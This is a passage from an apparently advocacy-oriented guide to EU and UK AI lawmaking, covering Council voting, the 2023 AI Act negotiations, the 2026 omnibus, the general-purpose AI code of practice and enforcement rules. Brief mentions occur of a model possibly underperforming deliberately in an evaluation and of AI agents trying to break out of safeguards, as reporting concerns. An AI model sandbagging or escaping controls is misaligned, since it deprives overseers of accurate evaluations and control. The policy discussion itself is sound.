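Disputes that the attachés can't settle go up to Coreper, the ambassadors' committee. AI laws go to the half made up of deputy ambassadors, who seldom vote formally. Instead, the chair listens for objections and works out whether the objectors could block the text.

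Ministers often get involved only at the end. The deputies settled the Council's negotiating position on the omnibus on 13 March 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reports. When the law was ready for adoption that June, the Council of the EU asked them in a note to pass it to ministers as an "A" item, which ministers approve without debate. Any group of ministers can approve an "A" item, so agriculture ministers can adopt a law on AI. Lobbying a minister just before the final vote is therefore usually a waste of time, and advocates do better to meet months earlier with the official who drafts the attaché's instructions.

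### What a presidency can do

The country holding the Council presidency decides how often the working party meets and which proposals get time. It also writes the compromise texts, so the other governments argue about its wording, much as MEPs argue about a rapporteur's. It represents all 27 member states in the trilogues.

In trilogues, the Council presidency can offer Parliament only what Coreper has authorised, and it needs a new mandate to offer more. The other governments also expect it to be neutral, and a presidency that openly pushes its national interest soon has trouble getting anyone to accept its drafts.

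Council presidencies last only six months, and the governments that hold them like to conclude negotiations before their term ends. Spain wanted a deal on the AI Act before its term ended in December 2023. Cyprus, which held the presidency in the first half of 2026, said it had worked on the omnibus "with urgency" (Council of the EU, *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*). A government that wants a concession can exploit this deadline by holding out until the presidency is running out of time.

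Ireland holds the Council presidency until 31 December 2026. Its ministers said beforehand that protecting children online would be a priority, which covers chatbots and deepfakes but not loss of control. Lithuania follows on 1 January 2027 and Greece in July. Lithuania has talked mainly about security and support for Ukraine, while Greece has campaigned for an EU age limit on social media. Neither is an obvious sponsor for rules on superintelligence. With Lithuanian officials, an advocate would probably do best by talking about AI agents that break into government networks. Presidencies plan their programmes a year or more ahead, so it is already time to meet Greek officials.

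### Why three big countries cannot block a law

According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, which must together represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. States with more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. An abstention counts as a vote against.

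The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427 amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) gives the population figures for 2026. Germany has 18.47 per cent of the EU's population, France 15.18 and Italy 13.19. Their combined 46.84 per cent is almost 12 points above the 35 per cent threshold for blocking a law. But a blocking minority must also include at least four countries, so the law passes if the other 24 all vote in favour, even though they represent only about 53 per cent of the population.

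| Governments voting against or abstaining | Share of population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 46.8% | No, because there are only three |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 47.0% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Denmark and Malta | 35.1% | Yes |
| France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium | Just over 35% | Yes, by about 105,000 people |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6% | Yes, because only 14 are left to vote in favour |

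The four-state rule stops the largest countries from controlling the EU between them, but it is easy to meet. If Germany, France and Italy oppose a law, Malta, with 0.13 per cent of the EU's population, could complete a blocking minority simply by abstaining. Anyone defending the law therefore needs every other government to vote for it.

The Commission has no vote in the Council, but it also affects how many votes a change needs. Until the late stage of conciliation, governments need unanimity to make a change that the Commission opposes. An advocate who fears that the Council will weaken a proposal should therefore stay in touch with the Commission officials who wrote it.

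### The joint paper of November 2023

By late October 2023 the negotiators on the AI Act had broadly accepted a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy then turned against it. At a technical meeting on 10 November their representatives opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's officials walked out.

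The three governments set out their position in a non-paper, which Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) made public. They argued that the Act should deal with the uses of AI. TechInformed quotes them as placing the risks in "the application of AI systems" rather than in the underlying technology. Developers would have had to publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Everything else would have depended on codes of conduct. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that these would have bound large and small companies that signed up, with no penalties at first.

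Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) notes that the codes were interim, so the governments had left room for stricter rules later. But a developer that refused to sign would have had no duty beyond the model card, and one that signed and then broke the code would have faced no fine.

Their argument is reasonable for risks that depend on how a model is used. The same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use is likely to seriously harm someone. The argument fails for dangers that come from the model itself, such as an ability to help design a pathogen. A small company that builds a product on the model can't find or remove that ability as easily as the developer can.

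Spain might have had the votes to overrule the three governments, but presidencies avoid overruling the largest members on a law that those members will have to enforce. Parliament would not accept a text without binding duties. With the Commission's help, Spain kept the tiers and turned the code into a way for developers to show that they were meeting legal duties.

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. Negotiators settled most of the rules on models during the first night and spent much of the next two days on police use of facial recognition.

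| | Parliament, June 2023 | The three governments, November 2023 | The deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose or foundation models | Identify and reduce risks; check data; register the model | Publish a model card | Document the model; inform customers; respect copyright; summarise training data |
| The most capable models | The same duties | The same | Also assess and reduce systemic risks, test for them, report serious incidents and protect the model |
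| Role of a code | Minor | The main instrument | A way to show compliance |
| Fines | Yes | Not at first | Yes |

Negotiators separated the most capable models from the rest with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in training. The Commission said at the time that this covered GPT-4 and probably Google's new Gemini. The models Mistral had released by then were far below it. Parliament kept binding rules but accepted that most developers would have no duty to reduce the risks of their models. The three governments protected their own companies from the heaviest duties, at least for a while.

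### The ambassadors' vote

The deal still needed the Council's approval. Three days after the trilogue, Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it would no longer invent. Belgium took over the presidency in January 2024. It had to present the text to the ambassadors more or less as it stood, because any real change would have reopened the talks with Parliament months before the European elections.

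France, Germany and Italy had 47.08 per cent of the EU's population, according to the figures the Council of the EU used that year. Austria reportedly had separate doubts about data protection. If all four had abstained, the AI Act would have failed.

On 2 February all 27 governments backed the AI Act. Germany had announced its support a few days earlier, and France held out almost to the end. The unanimous vote makes the law look safer than it was, but Council votes usually work this way. Without Germany, France had little chance of blocking the Act, and a government that expects to lose has good reason to join the majority and ask for favourable treatment later.

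### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the safety advocates

Many people blamed the joint paper on Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, and there is good evidence that both companies wanted what it proposed. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not models. Jonas Andrulis, who ran Aleph Alpha, said much the same. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's founding advisers and shareholders. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, accused Mistral of defending its business rather than the public interest.

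None of this proves that the companies changed the governments' minds. Ministers from the three countries had met in Rome on 30 October to discuss cooperation on AI, and they wanted European champions for reasons of their own. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had been making similar arguments for longer. Italy's signature is the hardest to explain this way, since the country had no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Their lobbying probably mattered a good deal in Paris and Berlin, where it gave officials who already disliked the rules a patriotic reason to oppose them.

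That reason looked weaker after 26 February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was also investing in it. The ambassadors had voted earlier that month. Several MEPs complained that they had been defending Europe's independence from American technology companies, when one of those companies was backing the supposed European rival. There is no evidence that the French government knew of the deal during the negotiations.

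AI safety researchers and campaigners also published letters against the joint paper, and on 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the AI Act would be a historic failure. OpenAI's board had sacked Sam Altman the day before reports of the joint paper appeared, and he returned within a week. Brando Benifei used the episode to argue that Europe could not rely on voluntary promises from company leaders. An association of small European technology firms also supported binding duties.

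The Future Society had proposed stricter duties for more capable models in September, a few weeks before the negotiators accepted tiers. Given the timing, the proposal may have influenced them, but Commission officials and MEPs were also looking for a way to spare small developers, and tiers are an obvious one. The simplest explanation for why binding duties survived is that Parliament refused to accept a law without them. Advocates deserve some credit if they made MEPs more stubborn, which is plausible but hard to test without the negotiators' notes.

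### Inside a trilogue

Negotiators in every trilogue work from a four-column comparison document. The one for the 2026 omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ran to 228 pages. The fourth column, for the draft agreement, starts out mostly empty. Negotiators normally mark each row green when they agree on it, yellow when it needs political approval and red when they do not agree.

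Staff do most of the work in technical meetings, which can happen several times a week. Assistants to the rapporteurs and political groups go through the rows with officials from the presidency and the Commission, and turn as many green as they can. Anyone who wants to correct a definition should talk to these staff, because the politicians may never discuss it.

The rapporteurs, a minister or ambassador from the presidency and a commissioner or senior official then meet for the political trilogue. They deal with the red rows, usually in packages, so Parliament might give way on one article if the Council accepts another. Nothing is final until the whole text is. In December 2023 Parliament kept the duties on models but accepted exceptions allowing the police to use live facial recognition. Only the negotiators know whether it accepted the exceptions in exchange for the duties. Either way,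 the danger for an advocate is that allies can trade away a provision they support to save one they care about more.

Trilogue sessions run late partly because both sides need to show their own members that they fought hard. Tired negotiators make mistakes, and the deal they reach is often a set of principles that staff then have to turn into law. Staff spent weeks on the AI Act's wording after the December deal, so an advocate who stops paying attention when the politicians announce success can miss important drafting.

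### How outsiders follow a closed negotiation

Advocates mostly learn what is happening from people who attend the negotiations, and those people talk to whoever they find useful. A lobbyist who can explain within an hour how a proposed compromise would affect model testing will also hear about the next one.

Journalists help by publishing leaks. On 22 January 2024 Luca Bertuzzi posted an 892-page comparison document for the AI Act, and an adviser to Benifei released a shorter consolidated text the same day. Companies and trade associations also get documents, and a Bavarian business association put the omnibus table on its website. National parliaments are a less obvious source. Austria's lists many of the EU papers it receives, including the omnibus negotiating mandate that the Council of the EU prepared for the ambassadors' meeting of 13 March.

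A 2001 regulation also gives EU citizens and residents the right to ask EU institutions for documents. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

The EU courts have been fairly supportive of public access to legislative documents. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the Council could not black out the names of governments behind particular proposals in a document on lawmaking. In 2018, in a case over documents Emilio De Capitani had requested in 2015, the General Court ruled that Parliament could not keep the fourth column of comparison documents secret as a general rule, and had to show how releasing a particular one would do harm.

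He won after three years, too late to help anyone trying to change a text still under negotiation. Even one extension of the first deadline makes the wait six weeks, about as long as the time between Parliament's mandate on the omnibus and the deal. Requests are still worth making because they show who proposed what, which tells advocates whom to approach when the law is reviewed.

### The omnibus deal of 2026

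Cyprus negotiated the omnibus for the Council. Both sides wanted to finish before the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

The negotiators agreed early in the talks on the new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. They disagreed over the rules for these products. Many already had to meet other EU safety laws, and Parliament wanted to lighten the AI Act's rules for them. Germany was pressing for the same inside the Council. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives in April that he wanted to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket", according to Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

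The second trilogue, on 28 April, was supposed to be the last (IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus*), but it ended without a deal after 12 hours. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise, and that the details of the ban on nudification apps were also in dispute. Nine days later, the negotiators reached a deal after nine hours of talks (Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026).

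| Issue | What the sides wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in machinery | Parliament and Germany wanted lighter rules for AI in products | The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly; equivalent safety rules go into machinery law |
| AI in other products, such as medical devices and toys | The same | The Act still applies, but the Commission can limit duties that duplicate other laws |
| Time to start marking AI-generated content | Commission: six months; Parliament: three | Four months, to 2 December 2026 |
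| Nudification apps | Both wanted a ban but argued about the details | A ban from 2 December 2026 |

The machinery change is the clearest sign of what a determined government can add to a proposal. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending two regulations, on AI and on aviation. The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also amends a third, on machinery. Germany did not get everything it wanted, and DigitalEurope complained that the negotiators had left out makers of medical devices. Parliament also wanted lighter rules, so the change can't be credited to Germany alone.

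The official summaries are unreliable on some of these details. The Council of the EU's press release, *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, puts the time companies have to start marking AI content at three months and mentions "implementing acts" for overlapping product rules. The law gives companies four months and provides for delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. An advocate who read only the press release might have missed that veto.

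The deal then went through the usual steps. The ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May and authorised Cyprus to write to Parliament promising that the Council would accept the text if MEPs adopted it unchanged (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026). The plenary approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, less than five weeks before the deadline.

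### What changed for frontier AI

The new law left the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models unchanged. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the five articles between them, which contain the systemic-risk tier, its threshold and the developers' duties. Advocates who wanted to protect those articles got the outcome they wanted, but it is harder to say whether their advocacy was needed, because the Commission had not proposed to weaken them.

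The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a developer's own chatbot, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Much of that work would previously have fallen to national authorities. They still oversee AI in some areas, including products covered by other safety laws, critical infrastructure, the police and the courts.

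When the AI Office investigates one of these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate. If a national authority asks it to investigate a suspected breach, the office must say within four months whether it will act. The law provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget, so advocates still have to argue for funding.

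The ban on nudification apps is a less useful model for a ban on superintelligence than it first appeared. It covers apps designed to make nudified images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The rule for the second group could also work for other dangerous capabilities. But under the law, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability. It applies when they put a system on the market or into service, or when someone uses a system to make the images. Campaigners against superintelligence want to stop companies from building it at all, and a developer could do great damage with a system it never sold.

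### Working in the capitals

Campaigners in Brussels can meet attachés from all 27 member states within a mile or two, but most attachés can't change their own instructions. The people who can are in their home governments, and how they decide varies a lot from country to country.

In Germany several ministries, often led by different parties, have a say in the country's position. When they can't agree, Germany usually abstains, which officials in other countries call the "German vote". An abstention counts against a law, so an opponent needs to persuade only one ministry to hold out, while a supporter has to win over all of them. In Denmark ministers need the backing of parliament's European affairs committee before they negotiate on important laws, so briefing Danish MPs can affect the Council's position directly. French policy depends much more on the president and a few ministries, and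 France is due to elect a new president in spring 2027.

National companies have an advantage in these conversations because they can talk about jobs. Foreign campaigners from Brussels can't make that argument, but local researchers and firms that build on other companies' models can explain how weaker rules would harm the country. Some specialist groups already exist, such as the KIRA Center in Berlin and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris.

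No AI safety group can afford staff in all 27 EU capitals. A campaign defending an existing law should probably start with Berlin and Paris, then look for the small member states most likely to join them. A campaign for a new law also needs allies in the governments holding the next two Council presidencies, since a proposal can fail without a blocking minority if it never gets onto the agenda.

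## Shaping the detailed rules after a law is passed

The omnibus did not change the AI Act's duties on frontier models, but the Act gives little detail about what developers must do. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Researchers had not agreed on any such protocols when the law passed, so a developer could claim to comply after either a week or three months of testing.

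Negotiators left gaps like this partly because methods of testing frontier models were changing so fast that anything written into the Act in 2023 would have been out of date before the duties applied. Parliament and the French government also found it easier to agree that a code would settle the details than to agree on the details themselves.

### Five kinds of document

| Document | Legal force | Who decides | When to make the case |
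|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Binding | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Before the Commission adopts it |
| Implementing act | Binding | Commission, after national officials vote | Before the vote |
| Harmonised standard | Voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following it complies | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | While national standards bodies are commenting |
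| Code of practice | Voluntary, but an accepted way to show compliance | Independent experts write it; the Commission and member states assess it | After each draft |
| Guidelines | Not binding on courts | Commission | During the consultation |

The Commission's guidelines have influence beyond their legal force because the Commission also enforces the rules on models. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). A company can interpret the Act differently, but it may then have to defend its interpretation in court.

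Standards take longest. The Commission did not publish the reference to the first harmonised standard under the AI Act until 19 October 2026, and that standard covers quality management for high-risk systems, not frontier models (HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026)). Delay can also weaken a law, and the omnibus text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late standards as one reason complying with the high-risk rules had become harder than expected.

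Frontier developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard for their duties exists. Advocates who won something in the code may therefore have to win it again in a standards committee, where company engineers can spend years.

### How national officials vote on an implementing act

The AI Act's most important implementing acts go through what EU law calls the examination procedure. The Commission sends its draft to a committee of officials, one from each member state, and a Commission official chairs the meeting without voting. The result depends on the same qualified majority as in the Council:

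- If a qualified majority votes in favour, the Commission must adopt the act.
- If a qualified majority votes against, the Commission cannot adopt it. It can change the draft or take it to an appeal committee.
- If neither side has such a majority, the Commission can usually go ahead. It cannot do so if at least 14 countries oppose the draft, or if the act concerns the protection of human health or safety.

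A group of countries that could block a law in the Council may therefore fail to stop an implementing act. Parliament has even less power. It can object that a draft exceeds the powers the Act gives the Commission, which must then review the draft but can keep it unchanged.

Advocates need to persuade the national officials who will vote, and to do so early. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that national officials would discuss the rules for enforcing the duties on AI models on 15 December 2025. The public did not see a draft until March 2026.

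### Who could veto a new threshold

The Commission could change the Act most by using a delegated act to move the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold for systemic risk. If it raised the threshold tenfold, many developers would avoid the heaviest duties unless the Commission designated their models individually.

The Commission must consult national experts before it adopts a delegated act, but the experts have no vote. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. They can't amend the act. An objection needs the votes of 361 MEPs in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If either institution objects, the old threshold stays.

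In the current Parliament, this veto favours opponents of strict rules. The European People's Party and the groups to its right together have enough votes to reject a lower threshold, whereas the Social Democrats, Liberals, Greens and Left would need 49 more votes to reject a higher one.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power. The power renews automatically in August 2029 unless either institution objects at least three months earlier.

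### The powers that matter for frontier models

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out most of the relevant articles as they stood after the omnibus.

| Article | Power | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Change the systemic-risk threshold by delegated act | Still 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| 56 | Assess the code, and impose common rules by implementing act if there is no adequate code | The Commission has accepted the code |
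| 68 | Set up a scientific panel by implementing act | Act adopted in March 2025; experts appointed in June 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluate models, under procedures set by implementing act | Procedures in force since 10 August 2026 |
| 101 | Fine providers, under procedures set by implementing act | Fines possible since 2 August 2026; procedures in the same act as for Article 92 |

Article 56 of the original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by implementing act. In 2025 the Commission took the milder step of declaring the code adequate. The omnibus then rewrote the paragraph containing that power and moved the job of assessing codes from the AI Office to the Commission as a whole. Advocates who want the code to have more force should check the current wording before asking the Commission to use the original power.

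The Commission also decides which optional acts to work on. LexisNexis (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that listed priorities under the AI Act and some "de-prioritised" items. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reports that procedures for general-purpose models were among the priorities. If an act that advocates want is not on such a list, their proposed wording will have to wait, however good it is.

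### Writing the code of practice

The AI Office began work on the code in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries. Participants could comment, but 13 independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the code in four working groups.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center in Berlin. The former Liberal MEP Marietje Schaake chaired the group on how companies govern themselves. AI safety researchers therefore helped write the text itself, which no campaign for signatures has achieved in Westminster or Brussels.

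The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants generally had two to four weeks to comment on each, and one comment period ran over Christmas. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those whose models posed systemic risk. It also replaced numerical performance indicators with more precise reporting duties. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline, and cut the 16 extra commitments to ten.

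The chairs also invited model providers to separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access, while civil society mostly had to make its points in large online meetings. The chairs needed to know whether developers could carry out the measures, and a company can explain its own testing better than anyone else. But a developer may call a test impossible when it is only expensive, and independent evaluators at the workshops could have told the chairs whether that was so.

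Under the final safety chapter, developers must write a framework for managing severe risks, apply it before release and report the results to the AI Office. They must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is therefore an ordinary compliance topic for a company selling models in the EU. The main weakness is that each company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, though it has to justify them.

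By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed binding rules on models in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the large Chinese developers have still not signed.

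Signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Campaign groups have no models and so cannot sign, so they have to learn from others how the companies and officials are interpreting the code.

### External evaluation in the code

AI safety groups wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, because a developer that tests its own model has a reason to stop looking for problems once the results are good. The European Parliament's 2023 position left outside testing optional, and so does the final AI Act, whose preamble says that testing can be internal or external.

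The code went further than the Act. Its first draft called for independent testing in fairly general terms. By the third draft, outside assessment before release was the default, except for models that were safe enough. Companies correctly objected that the Act did not require this.

The final version of the chapter kept external evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can go without it by showing either that its new model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or that it searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that training more of them would strengthen the code without any change to its text.

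The experts drafting the voluntary code could include duties that were not in the AI Act, since companies that disliked them did not have to sign. An implementing act that added such a duty would risk annulment by the EU's Court of Justice.

### Submissions on the enforcement rules

The Commission can also order an evaluation itself, and the rules for doing so are easier to trace because the draft, the final text and several submissions are public. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes extensively from the draft of 12 March 2026, which was open for comment until 9 April. The Commission adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July.

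In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) welcomed the Commission's power to obtain a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outsiders normally see only a model's answers, and he cited an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in which the evaluators could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, wanted the Commission to use such access only as a last resort because weights and source code are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

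| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | What they asked for | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a company to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Evaluators' outside interests | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | A declaration of interest |
| Evaluators who lose their independence | No rule on dismissal | Uuk: the Commission must dismiss them | The Commission may dismiss them |
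| A company's doubts about an evaluator | No formal objection | CCIA Europe: a right to object | The company may submit reasoned observations |
| Company logs of the Commission's tests | The Commission can have logging disabled and removed | CCIA Europe: drop this power; Uuk: keep it | The Commission can have logging disabled |
| Emergency measures before a formal case | Allowed | CCIA Europe: remove them; Uuk: allow them during a case too | Allowed, but still only before a case |
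| Publishing the results | No provision | Uuk: publish summaries | No provision |

Both sides got something on evaluators, but neither got what it wanted on emergency measures, which include keeping a model off the market. The dispute over emergency measures was probably the most important in the consultation. CCIA Europe claimed that the AI Act gives the Commission such powers only over AI systems, not over the underlying models. The Commission kept the power anyway, so a company subject to an emergency order may well make the same argument in court.

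The dispute over logs was more technical. A developer could use logs to watch the Commission's tests and adjust its model to pass them, but logs also help it notice intruders, and the Act requires it to protect its model from theft. The final text still lets the Commission have logging disabled where necessary, but omits the draft's reference to removing logging.

The draft listed forms of access up to what the provider's own employees have. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, proposed limiting access to what was necessary and proportionate to "the evaluation objectives". The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and still allows employee-level access.

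These matches do not prove that the submissions caused the changes. National officials were negotiating over the same text, and the Commission's lawyers could have noticed some of the problems themselves. The committee's papers from before and after 9 April might show who raised each point. The regulation does show signs of late editing. Its rule on dismissing evaluators refers to companies' observations under paragraph 4, but they are in paragraph 5, the same kind of error as in ControlAI's bill.

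### What a useful reply contains

The AI Office and its colleagues have consulted often since 2025 on high-risk systems, the marking of AI-generated content, the guidelines for general-purpose models and the enforcement rules. A consultation can cover more than its title suggests. The one on high-risk systems, which the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) answered, also included questions on the annual review of banned practices. Someone seeking a ban on superintelligence could easily have skipped it because of its title.

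According to that form, the AI Office would also summarise the replies as aggregated data and would not quote respondents, so striking wording is wasted in this kind of consultation. It is better to answer the questions asked, attach evidence where the form allows it, and send the best argument separately to the official in charge.

A reply to a draft legal text should name the paragraph to be changed and supply the new wording. Uuk also cited rules at the EU's medicines and food safety agencies to show officials that his demands had precedents. To preempt the objection that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, he proposed looser rules on evaluators' past ties to industry until August 2028. He also listed the provisions FLI supported, which matters because officials under pressure from companies need evidence that somebody wants a clause to stay.

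CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the emergency powers or, as a fallback, to require proof of a "direct and immediate" risk and give companies a hearing. The Commission accepted neither request, but officials who could not agree to the deletion had a second option to consider.

The reply should also request only changes that the document has the legal power to make. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) acknowledged that an implementing act leaves limited room for substantive changes, and kept its comments short. The consultation was about procedure, so a request to halt frontier AI development would have been out of place.

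### How much money matters

One expert can write a good reply in a week. Uuk's submission and CCIA Europe's were each a few pages long, and it would be hard to guess from their quality which side had more money. But FLI is rich by the standards of AI safety groups, and most others have nobody who could cite the European Medicines Agency's rules from memory.

The gap is wider in processes that last for months. The code took more than nine months and had four working groups, so a large company could send a specialist to each while a small charity sent the same person to all of them. Companies also have information their critics lack, such as what an evaluation costs and which safeguards are already in place.

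Industry seems to have gained more than its opponents from the small changes to the enforcement rules. Besides the extra week for replies, the final text lets the Commission ask companies how they would prefer to share live data, and it no longer says that closed cases can reopen "at any time". CCIA Europe had complained about the earlier wording on both points. But the final text kept the largest powers the group had attacked, so outspending the other side did not decide the outcome.

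Small groups can reduce their disadvantage against companies by dividing the work. If one group follows evaluation and another follows incident reports, each can know its subject as well as a company's specialist does. They also need to share drafts early, since a four-week consultation leaves little time to form a coalition.

### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

The Commission appointed two bodies in 2026 that give outsiders a more permanent role (Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI Act enforcement with new expert bodies*). One of them, the advisory forum, brings together industry, small firms, academics and civil society, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. It meets at least twice a year and writes opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. A campaigner with a seat will hear about plans early, but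 the forum cannot make the Commission act.

The scientific panel has more influence over frontier models. Its 60 experts may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them (Agence Europe, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, 2025). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk but has not been classified that way.

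The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert. On a full panel that is 31 experts, so a few alarmed specialists cannot raise one alone. After an alert, the Commission can use its powers to investigate the model. It doesn't have to, but ignoring a reasoned warning from 31 experts would be hard to explain if something went wrong.

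Outsiders cannot issue alerts, but they can publish evidence that panel members might use. A technical report on a model's behaviour will help more than an open letter. Companies that build on a frontier model can complain directly to the AI Office, so advocates might look for a business customer that shares their concern. Members of the public can complain only to a national authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers.

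### Regulations Parliament cannot amend

British ministers have far more control over the detailed rules. They write secondary legislation, usually called regulations, and then formally present it to Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the regulations. Under the negative procedure, they become law unless one House votes against them, normally within 40 days.

An MP who thinks a reporting deadline is too long can only accept it or vote for no deadline at all, and rarely wants either. The Commons last rejected a set of regulations in 1979.

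The Lords could in theory do more, because the Parliament Acts do not let MPs override a Lords veto on secondary legislation. Peers hardly ever use this veto. When they held up cuts to tax credits in 2015, the government dropped the cuts but also ordered a review of the Lords' powers. Peers more often pass a motion of regret, which embarrasses the minister but leaves the regulations in force. A Lords committee also examines new regulations and can draw attention to weak evidence or poor consultation.

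Outsiders therefore have their best chance to influence the rules during the department's consultation. The courts expect a consultation to be fair, even when ministers did not have to hold one. The government must consult before it has made up its mind, explain its proposals, allow enough time for replies and consider those replies properly. Greenpeace used these principles in 2007 to win a court ruling that the government's decision to support new nuclear power stations was unlawful. The government consulted again and reached the same decision the next year, so a court victory may only delay a policy.

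Guidance ranks below regulations, but a regulator's guidance can have considerable legal force if an Act requires courts to take it into account, as with the code that protects children's data. AISI's guidance has no legal force of its own, so developers can ignore it. If the parent Act allows it, ministers could give AISI's testing methods legal force by referring to them in regulations, without creating a new regulator.

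### The regulations planned under the cyber bill

Ministers have yet to write the regulations for the cyber bill's clause on AI incidents. Telecompaper reports that the government has promised to consult industry. According to HSF Kramer, the government also said in October 2026 that it would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators, and would look at how to report near misses. Neither account mentions campaign groups or charities, so these groups should ask now to be included.

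They could usefully press for answers to four questions before ministers lay the regulations:

- Does an AI agent that tries to break out count if a safeguard stops it?
- Who has to report: the developer, the business using the agent or the victim?
- How soon must the report arrive, and does AISI receive a copy?
- Can the government demand the agent's logs and access to the model behind it?

Near misses are easier to add to the reporting rules while the regulations are still in draft. If the draft covers only incidents that caused damage, an official can add near misses with a new sentence and perhaps a revised estimate of the cost to business. Once ministers have laid the regulations, MPs who want near misses included would have to defeat the government and throw out the rest of the reporting rules as well.

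Officials often begin drafting regulations before a bill becomes law, and may have made most of the choices by the time the consultation opens. The best time to send them a definition of a near miss is while peers and MPs are still exchanging amendments.

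## Moving a tactic from one capital to the other

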